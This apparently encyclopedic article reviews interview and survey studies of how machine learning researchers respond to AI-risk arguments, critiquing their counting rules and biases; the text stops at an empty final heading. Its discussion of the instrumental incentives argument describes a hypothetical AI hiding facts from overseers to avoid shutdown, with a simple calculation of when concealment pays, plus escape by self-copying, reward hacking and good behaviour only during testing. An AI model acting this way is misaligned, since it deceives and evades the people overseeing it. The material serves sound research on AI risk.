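# Interviews and community studies of how machine learning researchers react to AI risk arguments

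## The arguments researchers were asked about, and the ways of asking

Machine learning is a branch of computer science in which programs get their behavior from data instead of hand-written rules. Some machine learning researchers and philosophers think that more advanced machine learning systems could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2022, a handful of studies have presented some or all of the arguments for this view to machine learning researchers and recorded their responses. Some studies used long conversations, while others used questionnaires or had researchers read and rate introductory texts.

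### The case in three steps

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, presented the case for AI risk to researchers aloud, one step at a time. The project page *Interviews* reports 97 of these interviews, all in February and March 2022. Gates (2022) gave a longer version of the case in a Stanford talk, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*. The transcript *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* records the wording that one interviewee, a computational neuroscientist, heard.

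The case starts from the claim that people may build very capable general systems, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), that can do most or all human cognitive work. Gates described AGI to the neuroscientist as a system that could replace every present-day job, whether or not anybody chose to use it that way, and gave a "CEO AI" and a "scientist AI" as examples. The reasoning was an extrapolation from recent progress. In 2012 an image-recognition network, AlexNet, set off the boom in deep learning. Ten years later GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could write text, translate, and do some coding and mathematics. With continued money, talent, and improvements in algorithms and hardware, the same approach might scale up to general systems, or progress might stall until a new paradigm emerged. Gates did not assume either route, and asked whether such systems would ever exist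 and, if so, when. Interviewees were judging the evidence available in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

In the second step, the alignment argument, Gates asked the neuroscientist to suppose that the CEO AI exists and that its owner tells it to maximize profit while trying not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects. Profit can be read from the accounts, but nobody has a formula for exploitation. Gates argued that people are poor at turning values and preferences into mathematics that a system can optimize. The system may then do what its owner literally specified instead of what the owner meant, and the gap could widen as it searches through more possible plans. Gates then asked interviewees to judge the claim that very intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended," and that this failure is dangerous.

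In the talk, Gates supported this step with an example from an existing system. Designers wanted an AI to win races in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, but they trained it by rewarding points. The AI found a corner of the course where bonus items kept reappearing and circled there collecting them, which earned more points than racing. Gates argued that human values are much harder to write down than the aim of a boat race, and that they differ between people and cultures and change over time.

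The third step, the instrumental incentives argument, is about humans correcting the AI. Suppose the CEO AI needs human approval for any large plan and has to submit a one-page memo, but has far more information than fits on the page. It works out that including certain facts would lead the humans to shut it down, which would reduce profit, so leaving them out serves the goal it was given. Its motive to avoid shutdown comes from having a goal and being able to plan, even though no programmer gave it a wish to survive. Gates asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to make sure "that they are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals," and again that this is dangerous.

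This idea is also called instrumental convergence, a term the talk took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point more briefly with the example of a robot sent for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

The third step matters because engineers normally cope with the second by releasing a system, watching it fail and repairing it. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to prevent the repair, so its makers might get only one attempt. Gates needed further premises to argue that this could lead to extinction. An AGI could copy itself, earn money online, buy computing power and rewrite its own code, and it could find ways to kill people, including engineered pandemics. It would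 not need malice to do so, just as people step on ants without hating them. The leading companies might also lack the commercial incentive to get alignment right by default.

The three core questions did not include those extra premises or mention extinction. Gates raised existential risk with the neuroscientist only after asking all three. A researcher could accept every step as stated and still find the conclusion far-fetched. The second and third questions each combine two claims, that something will happen and that it is dangerous, so a person who expects frequent but harmless failures can't simply answer yes or no, though they can explain their view in conversation.

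### What the other studies put to researchers

Not all of the later studies tested this argument, and they did not share a definition of AGI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined it for survey respondents as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists," possibly with other advanced abilities. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) This definition is narrower than Gates's, since a system could meet it without being able to run a company, but in one respect it is more demanding, since the system must outperform the best humans. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Two of their survey statements mention AGI, but neither defines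 it.

Field drew statements for his survey from the Gates interviews. He used the language model Claude to extract the objections in 42 of the transcripts, then rewrote the top nine as statements for respondents to accept or reject. Several correspond closely to a step of the argument. For example, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" denies the third step, and "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" is a strong form of the first. Field also asked respondents how well they knew terms such as instrumental convergence, a question about exposure rather than belief.

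Michael and colleagues included a statement that AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster this century that is "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war." The statement doesn't specify how this would happen, so a respondent might agree while thinking of a faulty early-warning system rather than a machine that resists shutdown.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from 2025 about a different argument, which concerns AI taking over AI research itself. The interviewers asked about an intelligence explosion, which they defined as AI developing better AI, which develops still better AI, each round faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people. This argument is mainly about how soon Gates's first step might happen. Misalignment can come up as a consequence, as can the concentration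 of power in whoever owns the systems.

### What each way of asking can show

The best-known evidence on researchers' opinions comes from probability surveys, especially those by the research project AI Impacts, which ask thousands of conference authors to estimate dates and probabilities. A headline result, such as the median probability of human extinction, is easy to compare across years or groups, but it doesn't show the reasons behind the answers. Two researchers can both answer 3 percent, one because they think AGI is nearly certain to arrive and nearly harmless, the other because they think it is unlikely to arrive but lethal if it does. Evidence that the shutdown problem is solvable should lower the second researcher's estimate and barely change the first's.

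An agree/disagree survey ties each answer to a definite claim, but the share of respondents who agree depends on the wording and the scale. Agreeing that something is "plausible" is a much weaker commitment than agreeing that it "will" happen. One of Field's statements says that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks," which a person who thinks the risks are small can still endorse out of prudence. Michael and colleagues offered four answers with no neutral point and told people to choose a side even if they had only a slight preference, with separate options for calling a question ill-posed or saying they were insufficiently informed. Field used a five-point Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with a neutral midpoint. A researcher who leans only slightly toward agreeing therefore counts as agreeing in the first survey and as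 neutral in the second. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they were "reducing many complex issues into simplified scales." They also added meta-questions, which ask respondents to predict what share of their colleagues will agree, so their survey measures both a community's opinions and what its members believe those opinions to be.

Interviews can uncover the reasons behind people's views. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a fixed list of questions but may reorder them, skip some or follow up on an answer. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a related project that interviewed 17 AI safety specialists, justifies the method on the grounds that many opinions in that field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. Interviews can also turn up objections that no survey designer thought of, whereas Field's nine statements could only measure how common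 some familiar objections were.

Interview studies have small samples, and the interviewer influences the conversation. Gates often argued back when an objection seemed weak, so an interviewee's final answer to a question may differ from the first. Counting answers takes judgment, because someone has to tag passages of transcript with labels for similar answers. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) is an informal example of the method, based on impressions from chats, talks and poster sessions. It is useful for learning what irritates or interests people in conversation, but it is weak evidence of how many hold a view.

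*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) describes a pilot study, conducted with Collin Burns, in which conference authors rated introductory materials on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they found them. High ratings do not show that a text changed anyone's mind, and commenters on the post objected that a text which barely mentions existential risk is easier to agree with than one which argues that the risk is real. Field's survey randomly assigned each respondent to read one of four passages and asked how far they agreed with the nine statements before and after reading. The baseline passage was a news article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. This design can detect changes of mind if enough people finish the survey, but only changes that appear within minutes.

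### The studies and their authors

The table lists the main studies in order of date. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are leading machine learning conferences.

| Study | When | People | Who they were | What the study put to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, *Interviews* | February–March 2022 | 97 | 92 chosen at random from NeurIPS or ICML 2021 submissions, 5 recommended by others | The three-step case, in conversation |
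| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 480, of whom 327 form the reported sample | NLP researchers; the 327 had at least two recent papers at the field's main venues | Agree/disagree statements on disputes in NLP, four of them on AGI and major risks, plus meta-questions |
| Hobbhahn | Published October 2022 | More than 100 | Academics | AI safety, in informal conversation |
| *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* | Published December 2022 | 28 | Randomly selected NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR 2021 authors | Introductory AI safety materials, to rate |
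| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | Graduate students and published authors, about two-thirds of them academic researchers | Familiarity questions, nine statements and one of four readings |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 | Researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits | Questions on automating AI research, its risks and possible limits |

Most of these studies come from people who already took AI risk seriously. Stanford HAI, the university institute that hosted Gates's talk, presented the interviews as a way to learn how AI developers see the technology's benefits and risks. But in the talk, Gates said that AGI was likely within the audience's lifetimes and that society was ill prepared for it. At the end of the conversation with the neuroscientist, Gates also described themselves as "part of the AI alignment community." Participants in the reading test could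 probably guess Gates's views, as Gates said in the comments under the post, and one of the items they rated was Gates's own talk.

Field wrote his survey during a fellowship at ERA, a Cambridge program that also supplied most of the safety researchers in his sample. He warned that skepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic," but that undue alarmism has downsides too. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which supports AI safety research, paid for the 2025 interviews, and some of the interviewees were recruited with the help of professional connections made there. Hobbhahn also says he is concerned about AI safety.

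The NLP survey, by contrast, was written by NLP researchers at American universities, who modeled it on surveys of professional philosophers and devoted one of its thematic sections to AGI. Even so, one of them, Samuel Bowman, also wrote one of the texts that Gates and Burns tested.

An interviewer who sympathizes with the argument could bias an interview by pressing harder on doubts than on agreement, and a polite interviewee may give way. Outsiders can check Gates's interviews for this because 83 of the interviewees agreed to share anonymized transcripts.

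## How 97 researchers were interviewed and their answers counted

Gates's 97 interviews came from two projects that ran at about the same time. Eighty-six belonged to an academic study supervised by an ethics review board. The other 11 were a side project, and Gates published those transcripts first, in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). Six of the 11 interviewees had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and together with the 86 they make up the 92 conference researchers in the final count. The other five were mostly senior people whom Gates had informally judged "particularly useful to talk to about their opinions about safety."

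Gates noted that the five handpicked researchers had thought about alignment an unusual amount. The later analysis pooled them with the others, but they can't have changed the totals much. Even if all five accepted the alignment argument, excluding them would lower the share who accepted it only from 58 to 56 percent.

### The invitation and the people who accepted it

According to *Interviews*, Gates picked the 92 at random from 2021 conference submissions. But in the transcript of the Stanford talk, *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, Gates spoke of researchers who had papers accepted, which would be a somewhat more select group.

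Gates sent cold emails to randomly chosen conference authors and offered to pay them for their time. The email described a study of how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and the future of the field. It gave two sample questions, about the largest benefits and risks of AI and about how the recipient would like to change colleagues' perceptions. It did not mention AI safety or advanced AI, because Gates did not want the topic to affect who replied. Gates later recalled, without looking up the figure, that usually fewer than 5 percent responded. At 5 percent, 92 interviews would take about 1,840 invitations. Gates thought the low response rate had skewed the sample toward friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money. The interviewees were therefore not a random sample of conference authors.

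Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men, 8 were women and 2 fell into neither category. The analysts estimated a median age of 30 by assuming that everyone finished a first degree at 22. Sixty-six people (68 percent) worked in academia, 21 in industry, 7 in both and 3 at research institutes. PhD students were the largest group by rank, with 38 people, while only 3 people were full professors. The median h-index was 8, meaning that a typical interviewee had eight papers with at least eight citations each. The analysts left one person out of this calculation, who had an h-index above 200 and did not work mainly in AI. Fifty-seven interviewees worked in the United States, but only 27 had studied there as undergraduates. Eleven had been undergraduates in China and 11 in India.

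The study's percentages therefore mostly reflect the views of early-career academics. They know how current systems are built and where those systems fail, but few of them decide what a large company trains or releases.

### The conversation

Gates held the 86 academic interviews over Zoom between 2 February and 4 March 2022. At least one of the other 11 interviews, with the computational neuroscientist, took place later, on 24 March. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

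Gates changed the script during the study. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), from the first day, Gates announced four sections of questions and began with a "softball section" on what motivated Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher in Toronto. About 21 minutes in, Gates asked, "Sort of unrelated question, but do you have timelines for AGI?" Duvenaud gave his estimate without first hearing the history of deep learning that later interviewees heard. Gates soon dropped the motivation questions, and only 22 of the 97 transcripts include an answer to them. In the later *Interview with cvgig*, Gates went straight from the interviewee's area of work to the benefits and risks of AI.

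Once the interview format had settled, Gates first asked researchers what excited and worried them about AI, and then what the world would look like in 50 years or more. These answers are the closest the study comes to what people thought beforehand, because Gates had not yet presented any argument for catastrophic risk. Gates then asked the three core questions, on AGI, the alignment argument and the instrumental incentives argument. If there was time and the interviewee seemed willing, Gates also asked about policy, the views of colleagues and the public, and whether the interviewee would consider working on alignment.

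Gates asked the AGI question at the end of the short speech about recent progress. Gates also mentioned competition between nations and possible new hardware, such as optical or quantum computers, as reasons to expect more progress. Gates acknowledged that progress might stall but gave no comparable list of reasons for doubt, so an interviewee with no settled opinion had heard more reasons to answer yes.

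When researchers said that people could never create something with human creativity, Gates replied that evolution had done so. When they said that humans could physically stop a dangerous system, Gates suggested that it might foresee this and copy itself onto the internet. Gates also tried to steer people away from consciousness, on the grounds that an AI could be dangerous without it. In some interviews, the first two core questions took so long that the third never came up. In all, 96 people gave some answer about AGI, 95 about the alignment argument and 91 about instrumental incentives.

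### Tagging and release

Several helpers cleaned up the transcripts. According to the announcement *"AI Risk Discussions" website*, Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang then tagged them and Maheen Shermohammed did the quantitative analysis. Huang used MAXQDA, a program made for such tagging, and Gates did some of the tagging and made occasional corrections. The team created tags for recurring themes as it went. Some tags were simply "valid" or "invalid," while others recorded a reason. An interviewee could receive several tags on the same question, including contradictory ones.

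Gates had said that the 86 academic transcripts would stay private. On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed those 86 people to ask for permission to publish and to ask two questions about whether the interview had had lasting effects. Eighty-two replied and 72 agreed. The 11 people in the side project had agreed before they were interviewed, so permission covered 83 transcripts in total. Two interviewees, Duvenaud and Michael Littman, also let Gates publish under their names. The transcripts of the 10 people who refused and the 4 who never replied remain private.

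### How the counting rules change the totals

The analysts counted anyone who called an argument valid at any point in the interview as accepting it. They needed a rule because people say inconsistent things during a conversation of nearly an hour. Someone may reject an argument and then accept it after hearing a reply, or accept it in principle and then think of an objection.

For the alignment argument, this rule counts 55 people as finding it valid and 40 as not, with 2 unanswered. But 58 people called the argument invalid at some point. At most 40 of them never called it valid, so at least 18 said both, and the rule counts all of those among the 55. If everyone who ever said "invalid" were instead counted as rejecting the argument, there would be 58 rejections and at most 37 acceptances. The 18 and 37 are limits because the group of 40 also includes people who gave some other answer,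 such as being unsure, without calling the argument valid or invalid. Switching rules would therefore lower the share accepting the argument from 58 percent to at most 39 percent, with the same transcripts and tags.

The AGI question works the same way, and here the published tags allow an exact count. Seventy-three people said at some point that AGI would happen, 30 said at some point that it would not, and nine said both. The usual summary of the study reports that 75 percent expected AGI and 22 percent thought it would never come. The 75 percent includes the nine who said both, but the 22 percent excludes them, leaving 21 people.

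| How to count people who gave both answers | Alignment argument valid | Instrumental incentives argument valid | AGI will happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accepting (the study's rule) | 55 of 95 (58%) | 55 of 91 (60%) | 73 of 97 (75%) |
| As rejecting | At most 37 of 95 (39%) | At most 40 of 91 (44%) | 64 of 97 (66%) |

Both rules are reasonable. The study's rule counts people who accepted the claim at any point in a conversation with a well-prepared advocate, while the opposite rule counts people who never rejected it during that conversation. A third option would be to count each person's final position. This is probably closest to what most readers imagine when they see "58 percent found the argument valid," but someone would have to go back through the transcripts and record the order of the answers. Gates, in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, reports a small check of this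 kind, covering four of the nine people who both said AGI won't happen and gave a date for it. All four said "won't happen" first and gave a date later.

The same article uses a combined measure of sympathy, which counts only people who called both arguments valid. Gates considered it more robust than either question alone. Of the 68 academics who answered both questions, 44 percent met this standard. The measure still applies the generous rule to each argument, so a person who wavered on both can qualify.

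The analysts used yet another rule for the reasons people gave for disagreeing. They tallied objections from everyone who ever called an argument invalid, 58 people for alignment and 51 for instrumental incentives. The list of objections to the alignment argument therefore includes some from at least 18 people who are counted as accepting it in the headline figure. Answers about when AGI will arrive also overlap. The published shares for under 50 years, 50 to 200 years, over 200 years and "a very wide range" add up to 118 percent, because some people gave more than one answer.

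The analysts classified the researchers by subfield twice, once from what people said in the interview and once from their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and the two sets of labels did not match well. The share of deep learning researchers who never called the alignment argument valid was 55 percent with the interview labels and 35 percent with the profile labels, which put more than twice as many people in that category. The analysts preferred the profile labels, partly because they showed more clearly that fields that rejected one argument tended to reject the other. It is reasonable to look for that pattern, but a classification chosen because it produces the expected pattern can't also be independent evidence for it. Gates wrote that the analyses by field "were chaotic and should not be trusted."

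### Which results the weaknesses affect

Gates decided during each interview which questions to ask, and avoided some of them with people who seemed frustrated or unpersuaded. The missing answers have little effect on the results for the core questions. If all six people without an answer on instrumental incentives had rejected the argument, the share accepting it would fall from 60 to 57 percent. The effect is much larger for the question about working on alignment research, which Gates tended not to ask people who thought AGI impossible or the arguments invalid. Of the 55 people with an answer, 13 (24 percent) were potentially interested. Those 13 are 13 percent of all 97 interviewees, and the true figure is probably closer to 13 than 24 percent because the missing people were mostly the less receptive ones. The question about whether people had changed their minds has the same bias. The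 24 who said yes are 41 percent of the people with an answer but only 25 percent of the whole sample, and Gates called the 41 percent figure inflated.

Seventeen interviewees volunteered that misuse of AI was a bigger concern than misaligned AGI. Gates didn't ask everyone to compare the two, so 17 is a minimum, and the other 80 didn't necessarily disagree.

The tagging could have introduced errors in either direction. Huang could see who was speaking and what else they had said, and Gates did not check all the tags. A tagger who has just read a person's enthusiastic account of AGI may be more likely to read a vague reply about alignment as agreement. If so, the tags would exaggerate the correlation between beliefs about AGI and acceptance of the risk arguments. Plain answers are hard to mistag, so the totals for "will happen" and "won't happen" are probably more reliable than the counts of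 particular reasons. For example, the most common type of objection to the alignment argument, that ordinary progress would solve the problem, came from a tag that the analysts called very heterogeneous.

Gates's habit of debating doubters is a more serious problem, and the counting rule makes it worse. Anyone who conceded a claim once was counted as accepting it, even if they also expressed doubt, so the figures of 58, 60 and 75 percent are best read as high estimates of how many of these researchers would have accepted the claims without a debate. The debates probably also lengthened the list of objections, since people who have to defend a position come up with more reasons for it.

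The counting rule may also hide differences that Gates noticed. In the talk, Gates said interviewees were much less agreeable about instrumental incentives than about alignment, yet 55 people were counted as accepting each argument. Gates spoke before the analysis was finished, and the impression may have been wrong. People may also have agreed on the shutdown question more reluctantly or with more qualifications, which a yes-or-no tag doesn't record.

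Politeness would add to the upward bias. The interviewees had answered a stranger's email, were being paid, and were talking to someone friendly from Stanford who knew the subject. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that the relationship between the two people affects openness to discussion "separate from the persuasiveness of the arguments," and listed friendliness and status among the things that had probably helped. A colder or less credentialed interviewer might therefore have recorded fewer agreements with the same script. The study had only one interviewer, so it can't show how many fewer.

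Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, partway through the interviews, and interviewees brought it up. Gates thought the war might have made the world seem more unstable and strengthened people's concern about existential risk. The war also gave them something more immediate to compare AI with. Eleven interviewees said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks, and Gates attributed this partly to the invasion.

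## How the interviewed researchers answered each argument

Under the study's generous counting rule, three-quarters of the 97 researchers expected AGI, and small majorities accepted the alignment argument and the instrumental incentives argument. The researchers' reasons are more informative than these totals, because interviewees who disagreed with Gates often disputed different things. Some denied a premise, while others responded to a claim Gates had not made.

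Gates wrote in the comments under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most of the conference authors had not thought much about the world 50 or more years ahead. Their arguments were also generally less carefully worked out than those of the five handpicked researchers, so there are better versions of several objections they came up with on the spot. Lukas Trötzmüller later wrote an interactive guide with Gates's help, *AI Safety Arguments*, which pairs common objections with counterarguments and takes most of both from the interviews. Trötzmüller had reservations about the guide's rigor and thought some of the arguments needed more support.

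### Whether and when AGI will come

In *Interviews*, 32 percent of those who expected AGI said it would arrive within 50 years, 40 percent said in 50 to 200 years, 18 percent said in more than 200 years and 28 percent gave a very wide range. Some people gave several answers, so the analysts also assigned each person a single one, which was "wide range" if the person ever gave one and otherwise the earliest date they mentioned.

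| Answer | People who ever gave it | One answer per person |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 | 19 |
| 50 to 200 years | 29 | 24 |
| More than 200 years | 13 | 9 |
| Very wide range | 20 | 20 |
| Never | 30 | 21 |
| No date and no "never" | 4 | 4 |

The single answers are more cautious than the 75 percent figure suggests. Nineteen people expected AGI before about 2072, slightly fewer than the 21 who said it would never come. Four of the people who gave a wide range also mentioned a date within 50 years, but even counting them, fewer than a quarter of the sample gave a date that early.

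David Duvenaud gave one of the earlier timelines. In February 2022 he told Gates that expensive systems might do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well within five or ten years. Five or ten years after that, he said, so much computing power would be running these systems that "everything will change really quickly." He then called this estimate the mode of a log-normal distribution, meaning the most likely date in a distribution with a long tail of later ones, and added another 10 or 20 years.

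The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* thought existing technologies and approaches were very unlikely to lead to general AI. They said that growth that is about to level off also looks exponential at first, and that each small advance takes so much work that progress could stop at any of the remaining steps. They expected that a general system would need new kinds of hardware and some sort of body, so that it could learn and perceive at the same time. When Gates asked for a date, they said 50 years or more, but didn't know whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand. They did not doubt that AGI was possible, and they liked the idea of people building it.

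The people who said "never" most often explained that they could not see AGI coming from current progress. Their evidence was much like the neuroscientist's, but they drew a stronger conclusion from it. The limits of deep learning in 2022 can't show that no method will ever work, and Gates had asked about AGI by any route, including a new paradigm. These interviewees were mostly answering the narrower question of whether bigger versions of GPT-3 would reach AGI. They could have argued instead that nobody knew of a route to AGI, and that no evidence could count against a prediction as vague as "eventually." That would be a good reason to decline to give a date, but not to say "never."

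In the June 2022 talk, Gates replied that large models released in April and May, just after the interviews, had strengthened the evidence that scaling works. This addresses the objection directly, since anyone who reasons from current progress should revise their view as progress continues. For the same reason, these answers went out of date faster than the answers about alignment.

Other interviewees thought AGI impossible in principle. Some told Gates that human biology or creativity was special, and some found it odd to imagine people making something smarter than themselves. Gates replied that evolution had produced human intelligence. This is a good answer to the second group, because evolution itself has no intelligence. It also answers those who said that people would first have to understand the brain fully. It does not show that engineers can do the same with computer chips, or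 how long they would need.

A few interviewees accepted that AGI was dangerous but expected society to notice and stop the work before anyone finished it. Gates doubted that humans are good at stopping something with huge amounts of money and power behind it.

Nine people both said "never" and gave a date, so they may have changed their minds. Four of them said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 years and two said less than 50.

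### The alignment argument

Fifty-five of the 95 people who answered accepted the alignment argument at some point. Gates said many agreed partly because they saw the same sort of problem in existing systems. The neuroscientist "completely" agreed, but for a different reason. They said somebody has to state an optimizer's objective clearly, however good the optimizer is, and found it "very dubious" that a society or even a single company could agree on one.

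*Interviews* lists five common reasons for disagreeing. The first is that researchers will solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI. The most plausible version of this argument is that companies will have to fix the problem to make money, since nobody can sell a CEO AI that does the wrong thing. In *Interview with cvgig*, the neuroscientist made a similar argument about understanding how neural networks work. They said that companies earn money from small gains in performance, and that most conference papers report such gains without examining the networks. Once progress stalls, they argued, researchers will have to go back and find out what their networks are doing. Gates agreed that people who were really stuck would probably put effort into this.

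But that process starts only when the neglected problem gets in the way of performance. If a system works well as a product and misbehaves only once it has more power, its makers have no commercial reason to look for the fault beforehand. Gates could have pressed this point harder in the talk. Gates called the objection "a point of confusion for me" and said that alignment might not come with normal progress, given who is developing these systems and what their goals are. This shows only that a good outcome isn't guaranteed, which someone who expects ordinary progress to solve the problem can accept.

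*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* develops this optimism further, in answer to authors who doubt that humans can work out how to control superintelligent AI. Developers would first build trustworthy systems about as capable as humans, then direct them to work on the remaining alignment problems. The essay imagines 10,000 copies of the best researchers running at ten times human speed, which would amount to 100,000 researcher-years of work in one year. The plan still depends on making the first systems trustworthy, but they would be weaker than superintelligent AI, and people would have a better chance of checking their work. This makes the plan a stronger answer than a general appeal to progress.

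The second objection was that humans have alignment problems too. Employees, politicians and generals don't want exactly what everyone else wants, yet societies survive, so misaligned AI may be no worse than misaligned people. Interviewees who said this accepted that AI systems would have somewhat wrong goals but denied that this would be especially dangerous.

Gates gave three differences between humans and AI. Most humans have much less power than a very advanced AI would. People build AI systems, so they have a chance to align them. Humans also share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI's values could be far stranger. The first and third differences are good reasons to expect more harm from AI, but the second supports the other side because it is a reason for hope.

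Duvenaud's interview suggests another reply, although he was talking about governments. He told Gates that existing institutions could trap humanity in a permanent dictatorship even without AI, and that people had escaped this so far because such governments are incompetent and eventually break down. He also expected AI to make control easier. If he is right, the harm that misaligned people have done is a poor guide to how much harm misaligned AI could do, because a capable AI would not have the incompetence that limited the damage.

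Another group expected developers to test AI systems and add safeguards before releasing them. Engineers handle most dangerous technologies this way, and a fault that testers find and repair does no harm. The neuroscientist had doubts based on image-recognition software. A network can score well and still give a bizarre answer when someone artificially alters an image in ways that affect human vision very differently. This made the neuroscientist worry that such systems are "not really doing what we think they're doing."

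Gates's main answer was the third step of the case, and Gates told the Stanford audience that the shutdown question was there partly to address people who said "we'll test it." If a capable system has reason to avoid correction, it also has reason to behave well while people are testing it. Others have made related points about the limits of testing:

- *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares experiments on AI systems too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to studying human medicine using only lab mice.
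- Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast, that aircraft designers can go back to the drawing board after a crash, but nobody could do so after an AI had killed everyone.
- In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Cotra said she did not yet know what tests would convince her that a model had a deeply rooted motivation not to escape human control.

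Testing works well for faults that show up before release, but not for faults that a system hides or that do irreversible damage the first time they appear.

Fourth, some interviewees said that designers would not write an objective that caused the problem. This misses part of the argument if they meant only that designers will be careful. The people who trained the CoastRunners boat did not intend to reward it for going in circles, and Gates argued that good intentions don't prevent such mistakes. One audience member at the talk answered the alignment question by bringing up Isaac Asimov's three laws, which robots obey in his fiction. Such rules have the difficulty Gates described, since somebody still has to define "harm" for a machine.

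The objection is stronger as a claim that better designs exist, since nobody has to give a CEO AI a fixed formula for profit. During questions after the talk, Gates described research on systems that remain uncertain about their own goals and therefore have a reason to ask people what they want. If that works, the premise that designers must write down human values in advance is false. Gates thought the research was still at "a pretty basic level," and the system would also need some way to decide which people to ask. In 2022, the research offered reasonable hope for a solution but didn't show that developers already had one.

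The last of the five replies was that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. Gates invited this reply by asking whether systems would fail to optimize "exactly" what their designers intended. Nearly every machine fails that standard, and people use them anyway. An interviewee could agree that systems would fail this way and still reasonably deny that the failure was dangerous, so this is an objection to the second half of Gates's sentence rather than a misunderstanding.

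In his favorite analogy for the dangers of AI, Duvenaud told Gates that primates built something "very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned," and now nothing a monkey does affects the future of monkeys. The analogy shows how badly a group can do once another group has all the power. It is weaker evidence that a slight misalignment is enough to cause this, because primates did not design humans and had no chance to correct them. Small errors are tolerable as long as people can keep fixing them, and the instrumental incentives argument is about whether they will be able to.

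### Instrumental incentives

Of the 91 people who answered the shutdown question, 55 accepted the argument at some point and 36 never did. Some probably agreed with only half of it. When Gates asked the Stanford audience the same question, one person wrote in the chat, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger."

Interviewees most often objected that nobody would design an AGI's loss function in a way that led it to try to survive. A loss function is the formula that measures, during training, how far a system is from doing what its designers want. The CEO AI in Gates's example had no instruction to survive, so anyone who replied that no sensible engineer would reward a machine for staying alive had misread the argument.

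Other versions of the objection do reject the premise that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist being switched off. A system whose only goal is to finish its current short task has little to gain from staying on afterwards. A system designed to stay uncertain about its goals would also have less reason to resist, because an order to stop is useful evidence that its plan isn't what people want. Gates left room for such exceptions, saying that these incentives might arise if a system is "sufficiently agent-like."

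These interviewees had identified a possible solution, but they had not shown that developers would adopt it or that it would keep working. Companies want a CEO AI that can pursue profit over years, which an AI limited to short tasks could not do. A system that starts out uncertain about what people want may also become confident that it knows, and it would then have less reason to accept correction.

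A few people suggested not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down. Gates replied that a system operating in the real world would work this out for itself. That seems right, since an AI that can run a company would have to know that machines can be switched off.

The other common objection was that humans, or other AI systems acting as checks, would prevent the behavior. Gates wanted good oversight but thought it would take more than having a person watch the AI's decisions, because a system that reasons better than its overseer could deceive them. The one-page memo example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an honest memo would lead the humans to shut the system down with probability *p*. If the system leaves out the worrying facts, the humans discover this and shut it down with probability *q*. The plan has value *V* if it goes ahead and zero if it doesn't. The average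 value is then (1 − *p*)*V* for honesty and (1 − *q*)*V* for concealment, so the system does better by hiding the facts whenever *q* is smaller than *p*, for example if the humans would reject half of all honest plans but catch only one omission in ten.

Oversight therefore has to catch a system hiding its plan at least as often as people would have rejected the plan had the system disclosed it honestly. Interviewees who trusted oversight thought people could do this, but Gates expected the detection rate to fall as systems became better at reasoning than the people watching them. AI monitors could keep the rate up, as long as they don't share the faults of the systems they monitor or cooperate with them.

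Oversight can also fail without deception. Duvenaud expected people to realize too late that opaque agents were making most of their civilization's decisions. By then, he told Gates, turning the systems off would damage the economy so much that nobody could do it, and people with a stake in the status quo would marginalize anyone who proposed it. Some interviewees thought humans could always physically stop an AI, and Gates usually answered by describing how it might escape. Duvenaud's scenario is harder to dismiss because the off switch would still work, but people would choose not to use it.

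Another reply was that an AI will never become conscious. The argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since the CEO AI can hide facts from its owners without feeling anything.

Other interviewees thought it too early to predict how future systems would fail, and seven said they would need to know what type of AGI people were building before they could work on making it safe. Gates was "quite sympathetic" to this. Researchers in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress on alignment without knowing about deep learning, and waiting makes sense if AGI is 300 years away. But Gates thought AGI might arrive within 10 to 40 years, and so disagreed about the timing.

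Some interviewees wanted to see such problems in existing systems before considering working on them. In 2022 Gates conceded that "nothing like this happens in current day AI systems," and explained that those systems did not reason well enough or operate in complex enough settings. This left people with a prediction they couldn't check.

### Misuse and other dangers

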